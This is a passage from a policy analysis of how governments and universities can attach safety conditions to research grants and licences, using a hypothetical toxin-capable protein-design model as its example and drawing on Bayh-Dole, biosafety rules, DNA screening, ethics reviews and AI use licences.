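The Army demanded title, and the court upheld the demand. The company argued that it had disclosed all the technical details along the way and that the Army had suffered no real harm. The court replied that officials need a single, easily identified form, because otherwise they could never be sure which documents or conversations were part of a disclosure. Forfeiture still requires the government to take an affirmative step to claim title, according to a 2007 ruling quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

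Taking title to an invention gives the government much more control than marching in. As the patent's owner, it could refuse to license dangerous uses and sue anyone who infringed. But this power depends on a late or missing form, not on how dangerous the invention is, so an agency could not use it against a careful university that reported a dangerous invention on time.

The case may be more useful as a lesson in drafting. The court enforced a severe penalty without proof of harm because the contract clearly stated the required form, the deadline and the consequence. A safety condition could similarly require the university to submit a toxin report on a set form before it transferred any weights. The agency would have to determine that exceptional circumstances exist before it could make loss of the patent the penalty for a missing report.

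### Approval of assignments

A university or other non-profit may not assign its US rights in a subject invention without the agency's approval. The Act does not list grounds for refusal, so an agency could probably ask the buyer to accept safety duties before approving the assignment. It could do this once the research was finished and it knew what the project had produced, and it would not need to determine that exceptional circumstances existed.

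This power's main weakness is that it does not cover licences, and an exclusive licence can give a company almost everything it would get from owning the patent. In the hypothetical case, nobody assigns the patent, even when the foreign firm buys the start-up. Small businesses do not need approval to assign their inventions, and neither do non-profits that transfer them to an organisation whose main functions include managing inventions.

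### The argument about investment

Defenders of the Act worry that government intervention will drive away investors. University inventions are usually far from finished products. Companies have to spend their own money to develop them, and may be unwilling to do so if the government could later license a competitor or take the patent. Of the 52 university submissions on NIST's draft, 29 warned that price-based march-ins could make inventions harder to license, and 32 said the risk was a particular concern for start-ups and small businesses.

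Defenders of the Act point to its economic record. A September 2026 report estimates that the commercialisation of federally supported research by universities and non-profits added as much as $577 billion to US economic output between 2021 and 2025 and supported more than a million jobs. It estimates the total contribution to output from 1996 to 2025 at about $3.3 trillion. *Measuring the Impact of American Innovation* (2026) presents the study as the Bayh-Dole Coalition's own, so the coalition presumably paid for it. The estimates use self-reported data, which the coalition thinks probably makes them too low.

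The figures suggest that university licensing is economically important, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from the Act. Companies would have developed some of these inventions anyway. Some scholars argue that the Act slows innovation, because exclusive licences keep other scientists from using basic discoveries. The figures also do not show what a march-in would cost, since there has never been one.

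The argument that government powers discourage investment is strongest against those an agency can use late and unpredictably. A start-up could lose much of its value if the government licensed a competitor years after the company had raised its money. If the original funding agreement requires a safety test, investors can account for its cost before they pay for a licence. University officials told GAO that their licences already set deadlines for developing and selling the invention, so companies are used to terms of this kind.

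Investors would have more reason to fear a clause that let the agency take the patent after a safety breach, especially if a start-up could lose its rights because of a university's mistake. The agency could reduce that risk by promising to notify licensees of a breach and give them time to correct it.

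## Safety review as a condition of receiving money

Most powers under the Bayh-Dole Act take effect only once an invention exists. Funders of biology research intervene earlier by requiring a laboratory to accept a review of its risks before it receives public money. A laboratory that skips the review may lose the money. US rules of this kind go back fifty years and are the closest precedent for safety conditions on AI research.

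### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources. When biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe, and they held off certain experiments until they had agreed on precautions. NIH issued guidelines based on those precautions in 1976. Laboratories are bound by the guidelines because NIH makes them a term of its awards, and no statute imposes them on everyone.

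If an institution receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA, all such research there must follow the guidelines, "irrespective of the source of funding". A biologist who modifies bacteria with a company's money must comply if a colleague has an NIH grant for similar work. If the biologist does not, NIH may suspend or end its funding for all research of this kind at the institution, or require prior NIH approval for any such project there. This gives a university a strong reason to supervise researchers whom NIH does not fund.

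Most supervision happens at the institution doing the research. Each institution must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two with no other tie to the institution. Under the grant terms in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the committee checks that an experiment's procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. Since June 2025 the institution has also had to post the committee's minutes on a public website.

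To choose the precautions, a researcher first finds the organism's risk group. Group 1 organisms do not make healthy adults ill, while Group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot treat. The researcher then considers how the experiment might change the danger and proposes one of four levels of containment. For most experiments that carry some risk, the committee must approve this choice before work begins. A few also need NIH's approval, and many harmless ones are exempt.

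In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules from recombinant DNA to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. The rules would also apply at any institution with any NIH funding, even if that money paid for something unrelated. Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

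The draft is stricter about dangerous work and more relaxed about the rest. According to NIH's comparison (2026), a single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments alone. Institutions would have to tell NIH about any incident at the two highest containment levels, including a possible exposure, and post reports of all incidents online.

### Dual-use research and the 2025 order

The DNA guidelines are mainly about accidents. A separate series of policies deals with dual-use research, which could help people do harm as well as good. The first appeared in 2012, during a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. It required funding agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave research institutions a similar duty, which extended to privately funded work on the same pathogens and toxins if the institution received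 federal money for life sciences. In 2017 the government added guidance on pre-funding review of experiments that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

In 2024 the Biden administration combined these policies into a single framework that covered more pathogens. The framework did not require review of computational models, but it encouraged researchers and institutions to watch for models that could directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new toxin. The protein-design model in the invented case might well have fitted that description, but the university would not have had to submit it for review.

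The framework was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order on biological research that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new properties that make it more harmful.

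Under the order's severe enforcement terms, as summarized by PolicyRisk, recipients must certify that they do not run or fund the banned research abroad. One researcher's violation may count as the whole institution's. Violators may lose their current funding at once and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

The replacement policy took much longer than 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one. Meanwhile, agencies suspended projects that might fall under the ban, so for more than a year researchers faced the penalties and the pause without detailed rules.

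### The policy now in force

The detailed rules came on 20 July 2026, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. The agent becomes more harmful. This includes the creation of mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.
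2. It weakens a useful immune response or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. It resists drugs or other protective measures, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. It can infect different hosts or tissues.
6. A population of people, animals or plants becomes more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

Research that only might have one of these outcomes can still receive money after a review. The lead researcher must state in writing, before applying, whether the project falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single independent body for the whole government then has 90 days, where practicable,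 to recommend whether the agency should fund it.

After the award, the institution's committee must check at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. If the work turns out to meet the definition of the banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. This rule is similar to the trigger suggested earlier for the protein-design grant.

Researchers must answer in writing even when they see no danger, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of these negative answers each year. The Genesis Mission's red-team term has no such check.

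The policy also makes it easier for the government to sue. Recipients must confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act. Someone who knowingly makes a material false statement to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and a whistleblower may bring the case and keep part of the award. The confirmation would not settle whether compliance is material, because the Supreme Court held in Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. Courts should also consider whether the government refuses to pay in practice when recipients break the requirement.

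Much of this system is not yet in place. The independent body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 days in another to issue their guidance, so the deadline either passed on 17 November 2026 or falls on 16 January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already paused must stay paused until NIH's own requirements are ready.

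There are 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese-language report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of disaster the policy is meant to prevent. The report also quotes two critics. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous pathogen research, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage all infectious disease research.

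### The exemption for computational work

The July policy bans purely computational research, including work used to design new biological agents, only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) likewise describes the approach to AI as monitoring rather than prohibition.

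In the invented case, the university could train its model, find that it designs new toxins, and license the weights without involving the independent body. But if its biologists wanted to make one of those toxins with federal money, they would have to consider whether the experiment fell under the policy, because the policy counts toxins of biological origin as biological agents. The review would therefore come when someone proposed laboratory work at a federally funded institution, which a malicious customer of the start-up would not do.

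The exemption is a policy choice that the government could change. A federal agency already requires biologists to submit experiments for approval before they begin, and it could require the developers of certain biological models to do the same. Bateyko and Levy point out that the Biden administration exempted grants from its rules for managing AI's own risks but applied biosecurity controls to grants under the same 2023 order on AI.

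### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen

Someone who designs a toxin on a computer usually still needs DNA to make it, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that any customer ordering a dangerous sequence has a legitimate reason to want it.

The US government published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023, then turned to funding requirements under the Biden administration's AI order, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The resulting rule, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required researchers, as a condition of federal life sciences funding, to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from suppliers that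 follow the framework.

The rule puts the duty on the buyer, but it also affects suppliers that receive no grants, because they have to screen if they want federally funded customers. The weakness was that buyers relied on suppliers' own claims of compliance. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argued that this allowed dangerous gaps. It recommended outside audits, including tests in which someone places a suspicious order to see whether the supplier notices.

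The May 2025 order told the science office to revise or replace this framework too, and for more than a year grant recipients did not know what would succeed it. A new policy now exists, which Newsroom America listed in a technology news summary on 23 November 2026. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the policy workable for federally funded science but wants Congress to cover other buyers.

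Screening could limit the harm from the protein-design model even if nobody had tested the model before release. But AI can make screening harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in Science that protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that some screening programs missed them. After the programs' makers updated them, most caught far more of the altered sequences, though a small share still got through. The team tested the sequences only on computers, so it did not establish how many of the redesigned toxins would work.

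Funders could copy the structure of the rule for AI, for example by letting grant recipients use a biological design model only if its developer had passed an independent toxin test. A start-up that wanted to sell to universities would then have a reason to take the test even if it had never received public money. The condition would not affect a start-up that sold only to private firms.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

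Universities already review research on people, but those reviews exclude much of what worries critics of AI. Under the federal rules on human subjects, a review board should not consider possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study. A board could require a team to protect the volunteers who test a surveillance system, but it should not object that a government might later use the system against dissidents.

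Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. The review first covered grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants wrote a short statement naming each risk to society, a general principle for reducing it, and how they would apply that principle in their project. After the institute had judged the proposals on merit, members of an interdisciplinary faculty panel read the statements and either cleared a proposal or asked for changes. Researchers could not receive the money until they had completed the review.

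Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the scheme, published an evaluation of its first year in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 for small seed grants and six for much larger ones. It sent back ten of the 35 seed proposals for further discussion. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failing to include affected people in the research plan, dual use, and unrepresentative data.

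Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent thought it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programmes.

These results suggest that AI researchers will accept a review when funding depends on it, and that a panel can handle several dozen proposals a year. They do not establish that the review prevented any harm. The people who ran the scheme also evaluated it, using researchers' own accounts and no comparison group. Respondents had some reason to avoid criticizing a panel that might review their next grant.

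The panel also lost leverage once it cleared a project. NIH, by contrast, can act years later against an institution that breaks the biosafety guidelines, which is one of the main strengths of those rules. If the protein team had promised to test its model before release, the panel would have needed a continuing term in the grant to enforce that promise. Since Stanford was distributing its own institute's grants, the scheme is a precedent for how to design a review, but not for a government's power to require one.

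### Ethics appraisal in Horizon Europe

The European Union has a larger and more formal system for Horizon Europe. Applicants must complete an ethics self-assessment with a section on AI, where they state whether the project will develop or use AI, what concerns it could raise for human rights and values, and how they will address those concerns. Other sections cover dual use and potential misuse. If a project's methods rely on AI, applicants must also describe how they will make the system technically robust, and the experts who judge the proposal's scientific quality take this into account.

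Ethics experts then screen the proposals that did well in the competition and send those with serious or complex issues to a fuller assessment. Experts may clear a project, clear it on conditions, or find it ethically unacceptable, in which case the funder must reject it. The conditions become part of the grant agreement, often as reports the researchers must deliver by a set date. The funder can also order further checks during the project.

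An ethics panel could therefore require a European version of the protein team to submit a misuse assessment before sharing its model weights. The quality of the test would depend on the panel, because the Commission's guidance on AI ethics sets out broad principles, such as human agency, fairness and accountability, but no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The appraisal fills a gap in European law. The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a funding condition may be the only AI-specific safety rule for such a project at this stage. The Act could apply later if the start-up put the model on the market for other purposes.

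### UK grants for AI safety

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, considered governance when choosing a recipient. For one part of its Safeguarded AI programme, it planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop advanced machine learning, and asked applicants to show that they would have strong governance and security. This criterion works before the award, when the funder can still choose someone else. Unless ARIA also wrote the promised arrangements into the agreement, the winner could later change its board or relax its security.

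The government's AI Security Institute funds research on making AI safer. Its Alignment Project, for example, began in 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. Funding safety research is different from attaching a safety condition to the funding. A team might use such a grant to build a deceptive model to test ways of detecting deception, and that model could be risky if the wrong people obtained it. The institute ran an earlier round of grants with UK Research and Innovation, whose general terms cover research ethics and integrity. Those terms would give the institute some grounds to object to a reckless release, but a term naming the model and specifying who could receive it would give much stronger grounds.

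### How far biology is a guide for AI

The biological rules are the strongest support for the claim that the state may impose a safety condition. They also reduce but do not remove the earlier doubt about conditions that extend beyond the funded project, because the DNA guidelines have long applied to privately funded research of the same kind as the work NIH supports. A similar condition for AI could require a university with a federal grant for protein-design models to review all its protein-design models, whoever paid for them.

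The analogy with biosafety is weaker for controlling access to the dangerous result. Biosafety rules rely on keeping a dangerous virus in a laboratory with locked doors and filtered air, and moving it takes equipment and some skill. Model weights are easier to take, because a departing student could copy them onto a small drive while the original stays on the server. A review of where and how a team works therefore protects less in AI than in biology, unless the university also limits who can download the weights and records each transfer.

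Biologists also have to worry about information escaping, because laboratories can make some viruses from a published genetic sequence. The July policy therefore includes an "information hazard" among the consequences reviewers should consider. But its main power is to stop an experiment, whereas the protein-design model becomes more dangerous when someone shares it.

Biology also seems to have clearer standards. A committee can look up a pathogen's risk group and find the usual level of containment, but universities have no comparable list of dangerous AI models. An entry for anthrax will still apply next year, whereas a list of AI models would be out of date within months, and a developer could change a listed model enough to make it arguable whether its entry still applied.

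However, reviews in biology never relied on lists alone. The DNA guidelines describe risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process" and call for researchers to consider how an experiment might change an organism. The July policy goes further by replacing a list-based approach with a risk-based one. The US government now reviews pathogen research without a list, so the lack of one does not make AI review impossible. The complaints from Lipsitch and others suggest that reviewing without a list makes it uncertain which projects the rules cover.

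Defenders of AI review can reply that the review should focus on capabilities. The seven outcomes in the July policy are already capabilities of a kind, since they describe what a modified pathogen could do, whatever its name. An AI rule could similarly be based on what a model enables its users to do. For the protein-design model, the funder could specify a set of toxin-design tasks and require a further review if users with the model did much better on them than users with tools that anyone can download. The funder would compare the model with public tools because withholding it would do little good if they worked equally well.

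This reply is sound, but it changes when the review has to take place. A biosafety committee can often judge an experiment from the proposal, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. The AI review would need at least two stages, one before the award to decide which tests the project needs and one before release to examine the results. The test can also underestimate the danger, because a later user might train the model further or combine it with other software. The funder would therefore need to set its limit somewhat below the level it considers dangerous, and update the tasks as public tools improved.

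Enforcement depends on people who understand the risk. Biosafety committees have had decades to train members and develop routines, but they still face a conflict of interest, because a university that finds a serious violation may lose money by reporting it. Few universities have a comparable committee for AI. The Stanford panel shows that a university can assemble reviewers from existing staff, but that panel looked for a wide range of social harms. Judging whether a toxin test is good enough takes much narrower expertise, which a small university may not have. A national body like the one in the July policy could supply that expertise if local reviewers referred the right projects to it.

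Examples from biology also suggest that safety reviews can delay research by very different amounts. The Stanford panel asked for a short statement and cleared most seed grants without further discussion, so it probably caused very little delay. The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research held up tuberculosis projects for more than a year while officials worked out the rules. An AI funder could avoid a similar delay by publishing the tests and appointing the reviewers before the condition takes effect. It could also let low-risk projects through on a written statement, as NIH now proposes to do for some experiments with a single reviewer.

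### Privately funded work

Funding conditions leave out people who do not need the funding. According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent reviews, and warned that not doing so may affect their chances of federal funding later. Institutions that do receive it must also report their privately funded dangerous gain-of-function research once a year, so officials will learn about some of the research done with private money.

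DNA screening has the same gap, and many people who might otherwise resist regulation want Congress to close it. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for everyone. The heads of major AI companies supported the call, according to GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support in both parties and in the industry, but lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. Hopkins also suggests that making screening a condition of access to the US market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty, because they would want American customers.

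The gap is larger in AI than in biology because the leading AI companies could decline a federal grant, while a university with hundreds of NIH grants cannot easily give them all up to avoid a biosafety rule. An institution-wide condition might even backfire. A company that would have accepted a toxin test on one Genesis Mission project might withdraw if the agreement also required it to submit all its other biological models for review. The department would then lose its influence over the funded model as well.

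## Use restrictions in patent and model licences

A company that turns down public grants may still need a licence to something developed with one. The university that owns it can limit how the company uses it, and a funder can require the university to set such limits. Universities have licensed biological inventions with limits on their use for decades, and many AI developers attach lists of forbidden uses to their models.

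### How a licence limits use

A field-of-use limit restricts a licence to one purpose. The Supreme Court enforced such a limit in General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric (1938). A manufacturer had a patent licence to make amplifiers for home radio but sold some to a company that equipped cinemas, and both companies knew that the licence did not allow this. The Court held that both had infringed the patent.

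A licence can instead permit every use except those on a list. The difference matters most for uses that nobody foresaw. If the start-up's licence for the protein-design model covers only the discovery of human medicines, the start-up has to ask the university before designing pesticides. If the licence permits everything except designing toxins, the start-up can design them without asking, though the two sides may later argue about whether a pesticide is a toxin. The field-of-use limit is safer, but it delays more harmless work.

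A termination clause lets the university end the licence if the licensee breaches it, usually after giving the licensee notice and time to correct the problem. Ending a patent licence withdraws permission to use the invention, but a licence for model weights also has to require the licensee to delete its copies.

A flow-down clause extends the limits to the start-up's own customers and sublicensees. Patent licences need one partly because of a rule called exhaustion. In Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017), the Supreme Court held that once a patent owner sells a product, it can no longer use the patent to control what buyers do with it. The same is true when a licensee makes a sale that its licence allows. If the start-up sold laboratory machines that contained a patented invention, the university could restrict the buyers only through contracts.

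### Conditions and promises

A licensor can write the same use restriction as a condition of the permission or as a separate promise by the licensee. A licensee that breaks a condition is acting without permission and may be infringing a patent or copyright. Breaking a separate promise is only a breach of contract.

The leading case on this distinction is Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Its licence let anyone copy and change the software "provided that" they met certain terms, such as saying what they had changed. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without the authors' names or the other required notices. The trial court treated the terms as promises, but the Federal Circuit held that they were conditions because "provided that" usually introduces a condition under California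 law. Jacobsen could therefore sue for copyright infringement. The case settled in 2010.

The distinction between infringement and breach of contract matters for safety because the remedies differ. A court can order a licensee to stop infringing, but it usually remedies a breach of contract by awarding compensation for the licensor's own loss. A university loses little money if one of the start-up's customers poisons someone, so it would receive little compensation. The university could partly solve this by writing other remedies into the contract, such as a fixed payment for each breach.

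Breaching a licence term is not always copyright infringement, even if the licence calls the term a condition. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who used software to play an online game automatically, which the game's licence banned, broke the contract but did not infringe copyright. The ban did not concern any of the rights that copyright reserves to the owner, which include copying and distribution but no general right to control use.

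A patent includes the right to stop others from using an invention, so use restrictions fit patents better than model licences. Suppose a university licenses a patented training method to a start-up for one field. The university could sue for infringement if the start-up used the method to train a model outside that field, but would probably have to rely on contract if the start-up asked the finished model to design a toxin.

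A licensor that relies only on an infringement claim may also be unable to terminate the licence. The law firm Finnegan describes a dispute between two semiconductor companies, MACOM and Infineon, in which MACOM had a licence to use Infineon's patents in a defined field. Infineon accused MACOM of selling products outside that field and treated the licence as terminated. The Federal Circuit held that such sales may have infringed the patents but did not breach the licence, because MACOM had not promised to stay inside the field. A court order therefore stopped Infineon from treating the licence as terminated. A careful university would limit the permission, have the start-up promise to respect the limit, and state in the licence that breaking the promise is a ground for termination.

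### CRISPR and embryonic stem cells

The Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, holds important patents on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. NIH paid for some of the research. In 2016 the Broad licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto for use in agriculture, but excluded three uses:

- gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population
- sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year
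- work on tobacco for smoking

The Broad Institute's licence to Editas, a company developing medicines, excludes the editing of human embryos and reproductive cells. The Broad also bans licensees from making sterile seeds and gene drives. The ban on gene drives is meant to prevent ecological damage that might be irreversible, but the ban on sterile seeds mainly protects farmers' incomes, so not all of these limits are safety conditions. Because the Broad chose the limits itself, they are a precedent for what a university can put in a licence, but not for a funder requiring such limits.

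The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which manages patents for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had set similar limits on the use of embryonic stem cells. James Thomson, a biologist at the university, isolated such cells from monkeys with federal support and then, in 1998, from human embryos with private money. The foundation's subsidiary WiCell distributed the human cells. A 2001 agreement with WiCell let government scientists use the cells in research but, on ethical grounds, barred them from mixing the cells with an intact embryo, implanting them in a uterus or trying to make a whole embryo from them.

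A laboratory that receives a few stem cells can grow many more in culture, much as a recipient of model weights can copy them. WiCell therefore could not control the cells just by guarding its own supply, and had to rely on the terms recipients accepted.

There is little public evidence about whether licensees kept to these limits. No lawsuit over a breach seems to be public. Licensees may have complied, they may never have wanted to do the forbidden things, or nobody may have checked. Even a good record in biology would be weak evidence that such limits would work for AI, because Monsanto could hardly have sold a gene drive to farmers unnoticed, whereas the start-up could run a forbidden request privately on its own computers.

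The limits also affect only people who want a licence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited with CRISPR when they were embryos. A Chinese court imprisoned him for practising medicine illegally. The Broad's exclusion of embryo editing seems to have played no part in the case.

### The Texas A&M licence

A recent case about a Texas A&M University licence concerns what happens when a licensee changes its business. As a doctoral student there, Kiran Gunnam invented ways to transmit information over noisy channels, and the university patented them. Gunnam's wife, Annapurna Yarlagadda, co-founded TexasLDPC in 2014 to develop and sublicense the technology. The company took an exclusive licence from the university and, in 2018, sued the chip maker Broadcom for infringement.

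Texas A&M's licence to TexasLDPC ends automatically if the company, for example, goes bankrupt or "ceases its business operations". The trial judge, Bibas (2023), in *TexasLDPC Inc. v. Broadcom Inc*, found that by the summer of 2019 the company had run out of money for development and licensing and was doing nothing but suing Broadcom. Bibas interpreted "business operations" to mean development and licensing, so he concluded that the licence had ended in 2019 and dismissed the case. Before the ruling, Texas A&M had signed a supplementary agreement stating that enforcement had always been part of the business, but Bibas held that it came too late to revive the licence.

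On 14 September 2026, the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal of TexasLDPC's infringement suit against Broadcom in a precedential decision (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Reverses Dismissal of TexasLDPC’s Infringement Suit Against Broadcom*). TexasLDPC had become a patent assertion entity, or non-practising entity (NPE), which makes its money from claims against others instead of from products. According to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Saves Broadcom IP Suit, Says License Was Intact*, the court held that the company did not lose its right to sue when it switched to enforcing intellectual property.

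Texas A&M was content for the licence to continue, but another university might not be. Lawyers cited in Law360's *Universities May Want To Put NPE Clauses In IP Licenses* concluded that universities will have to decide early how they want their patents used. Eleven major research universities and the Association of American Medical Colleges had already considered this problem in a 2007 accord, which Contreras (2023) studied in *In The Public Interest*. The accord set out points to consider in licensing, including limits on dealings with patent assertion entities, but its terms bind a licensee only if the university puts them in the licence.

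A safety condition should name the events that end the licence. The university should list the changes that worry it, such as the start-up releasing an altered model without testing it, or switching from developing drugs to selling protein designs to anyone who pays. A clause about going out of business would not cover that switch.

It should also be wary of automatic termination. On Bibas's interpretation, the TexasLDPC licence had ended four years earlier, but the company was still relying on it in court. A written notice would make the end date clear. For serious dangers, the licence could require the start-up to suspend its service as soon as it received the notice, even if it had longer to correct the breach.

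The university also needs to keep its own right to sue. In A.L.M. v. Zydex (2026), the Federal Circuit considered an owner that had granted an exclusive worldwide licence to several patents. The lawyers Berlenbach, Regan and Kacedon explain that the owner could still sue infringers because it had kept real rights, including the right to take part in enforcement, approve sublicences and collect royalties. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Owner Ability to Sue After Licensing Clarified on Appeal* (2026) describes the decision as narrowing the circumstances in which owners lose the right to sue by licensing their patents. A right to approve sublicences would also help safety by letting the university turn away careless sublicensees.

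### Behavioural-use licences for AI

AI developers have written use limits into standard licences that anyone can attach to a model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) made the case for doing so. It argues that ethical guidelines are not enforceable and legislation is slow. A developer worried about misuse could withhold a model, but that would also keep it from people with good reasons to use it. A licence would let the developer share the model and forbid particular uses. The paper acknowledges that the owner would have to detect violations and be prepared to sue for breach of contract or infringement.

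These licences, often called responsible AI licences or RAIL, spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counts them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. RAIL-licensed repositories rose from 209 in September 2022, about 1 per cent of those with a licence, to 41,700 by January 2024, or 24 per cent. Only the permissive Apache licence was more common, at 38 per cent. Another 3,566 repositories used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use.

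The count overstates how many developers chose such a licence. Text-to-image models were the most common type under RAIL licences, and McDuff and colleagues link this to Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released under one. Its licence requires people who share altered versions to pass on the use limits, so one licensing decision probably accounts for thousands of repositories. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads. The figures suggest that flow-down clauses can get people to copy the terms, but they are not evidence that users obey them.

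McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences address discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly every clause prohibits a use, and none requires a test before release. The researchers recommended standard clauses that developers could adapt to fields such as medicine, because a confusing variety of licences could make them less effective.

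Some prominent developers have since dropped use limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence with a list of forbidden uses, but a month later it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. OpenAI chose the Apache licence for the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

### BLOOM, Ai2's models and Apertus

Publicly supported models have also carried use restrictions. BLOOM, a multilingual language model released in 2022, was developed by BigScience, a project involving more than a thousand researchers, and trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Its licence allows people to adapt the model but prohibits uses that include breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information to harm others, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes the model or a version of it must impose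 the same limits on users.

In 2023, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, introduced its ImpACT licences, which classed each model or dataset as low, medium or high risk and allowed less redistribution as the risk rose. Ai2 used the medium-risk licence for Dolma, a large collection of training text, but switched Dolma to a more permissive licence in 2024. It released its OLMo language models under Apache 2.0.

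Large-scale public funding for Ai2 came after the institute had tried use limits and moved away from them. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science, $75 million of it from the foundation.

Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, also uses Apache 2.0. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre. They added a separate acceptable use policy, which mainly concerns personal data. Users accept responsibility for complying with data protection law and agree to cover the universities' costs if third parties bring claims over their use. The policy also recommends that users regularly download a filter that removes personal data from the model's output. These terms protect the universities and people whose data the model might reveal, but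 do not list dangerous uses.

The three examples suggest that public funders have supported models with or without use limits, and that the developers usually decided whether to set them. All three are general language models, and permissive licensing may have been reasonable because stronger models were available elsewhere. The same reasoning might not hold for the protein-design model.

### Whether the terms rest on an enforceable right

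The legal basis of many model licences is doubtful. Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid. They think copyright probably does not cover model weights, in which case a developer that has published its weights may have nothing to license. The copyright remedy in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* would then be unavailable.

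That leaves contract law, where Henderson and Lemley see two further problems. Some US courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, because they hold that federal law overrides such contracts. And if a user posts a model's output online, a stranger can use it without agreeing to any contract.

Henderson and Lemley also point out that, when they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts but none had sued for money or for a court order to stop a forbidden use. People openly used image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, although the licences forbade it. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that did this. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislation should decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, and that developers should rely more on technical safeguards. They also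 warn that private terms can discourage good-faith research.

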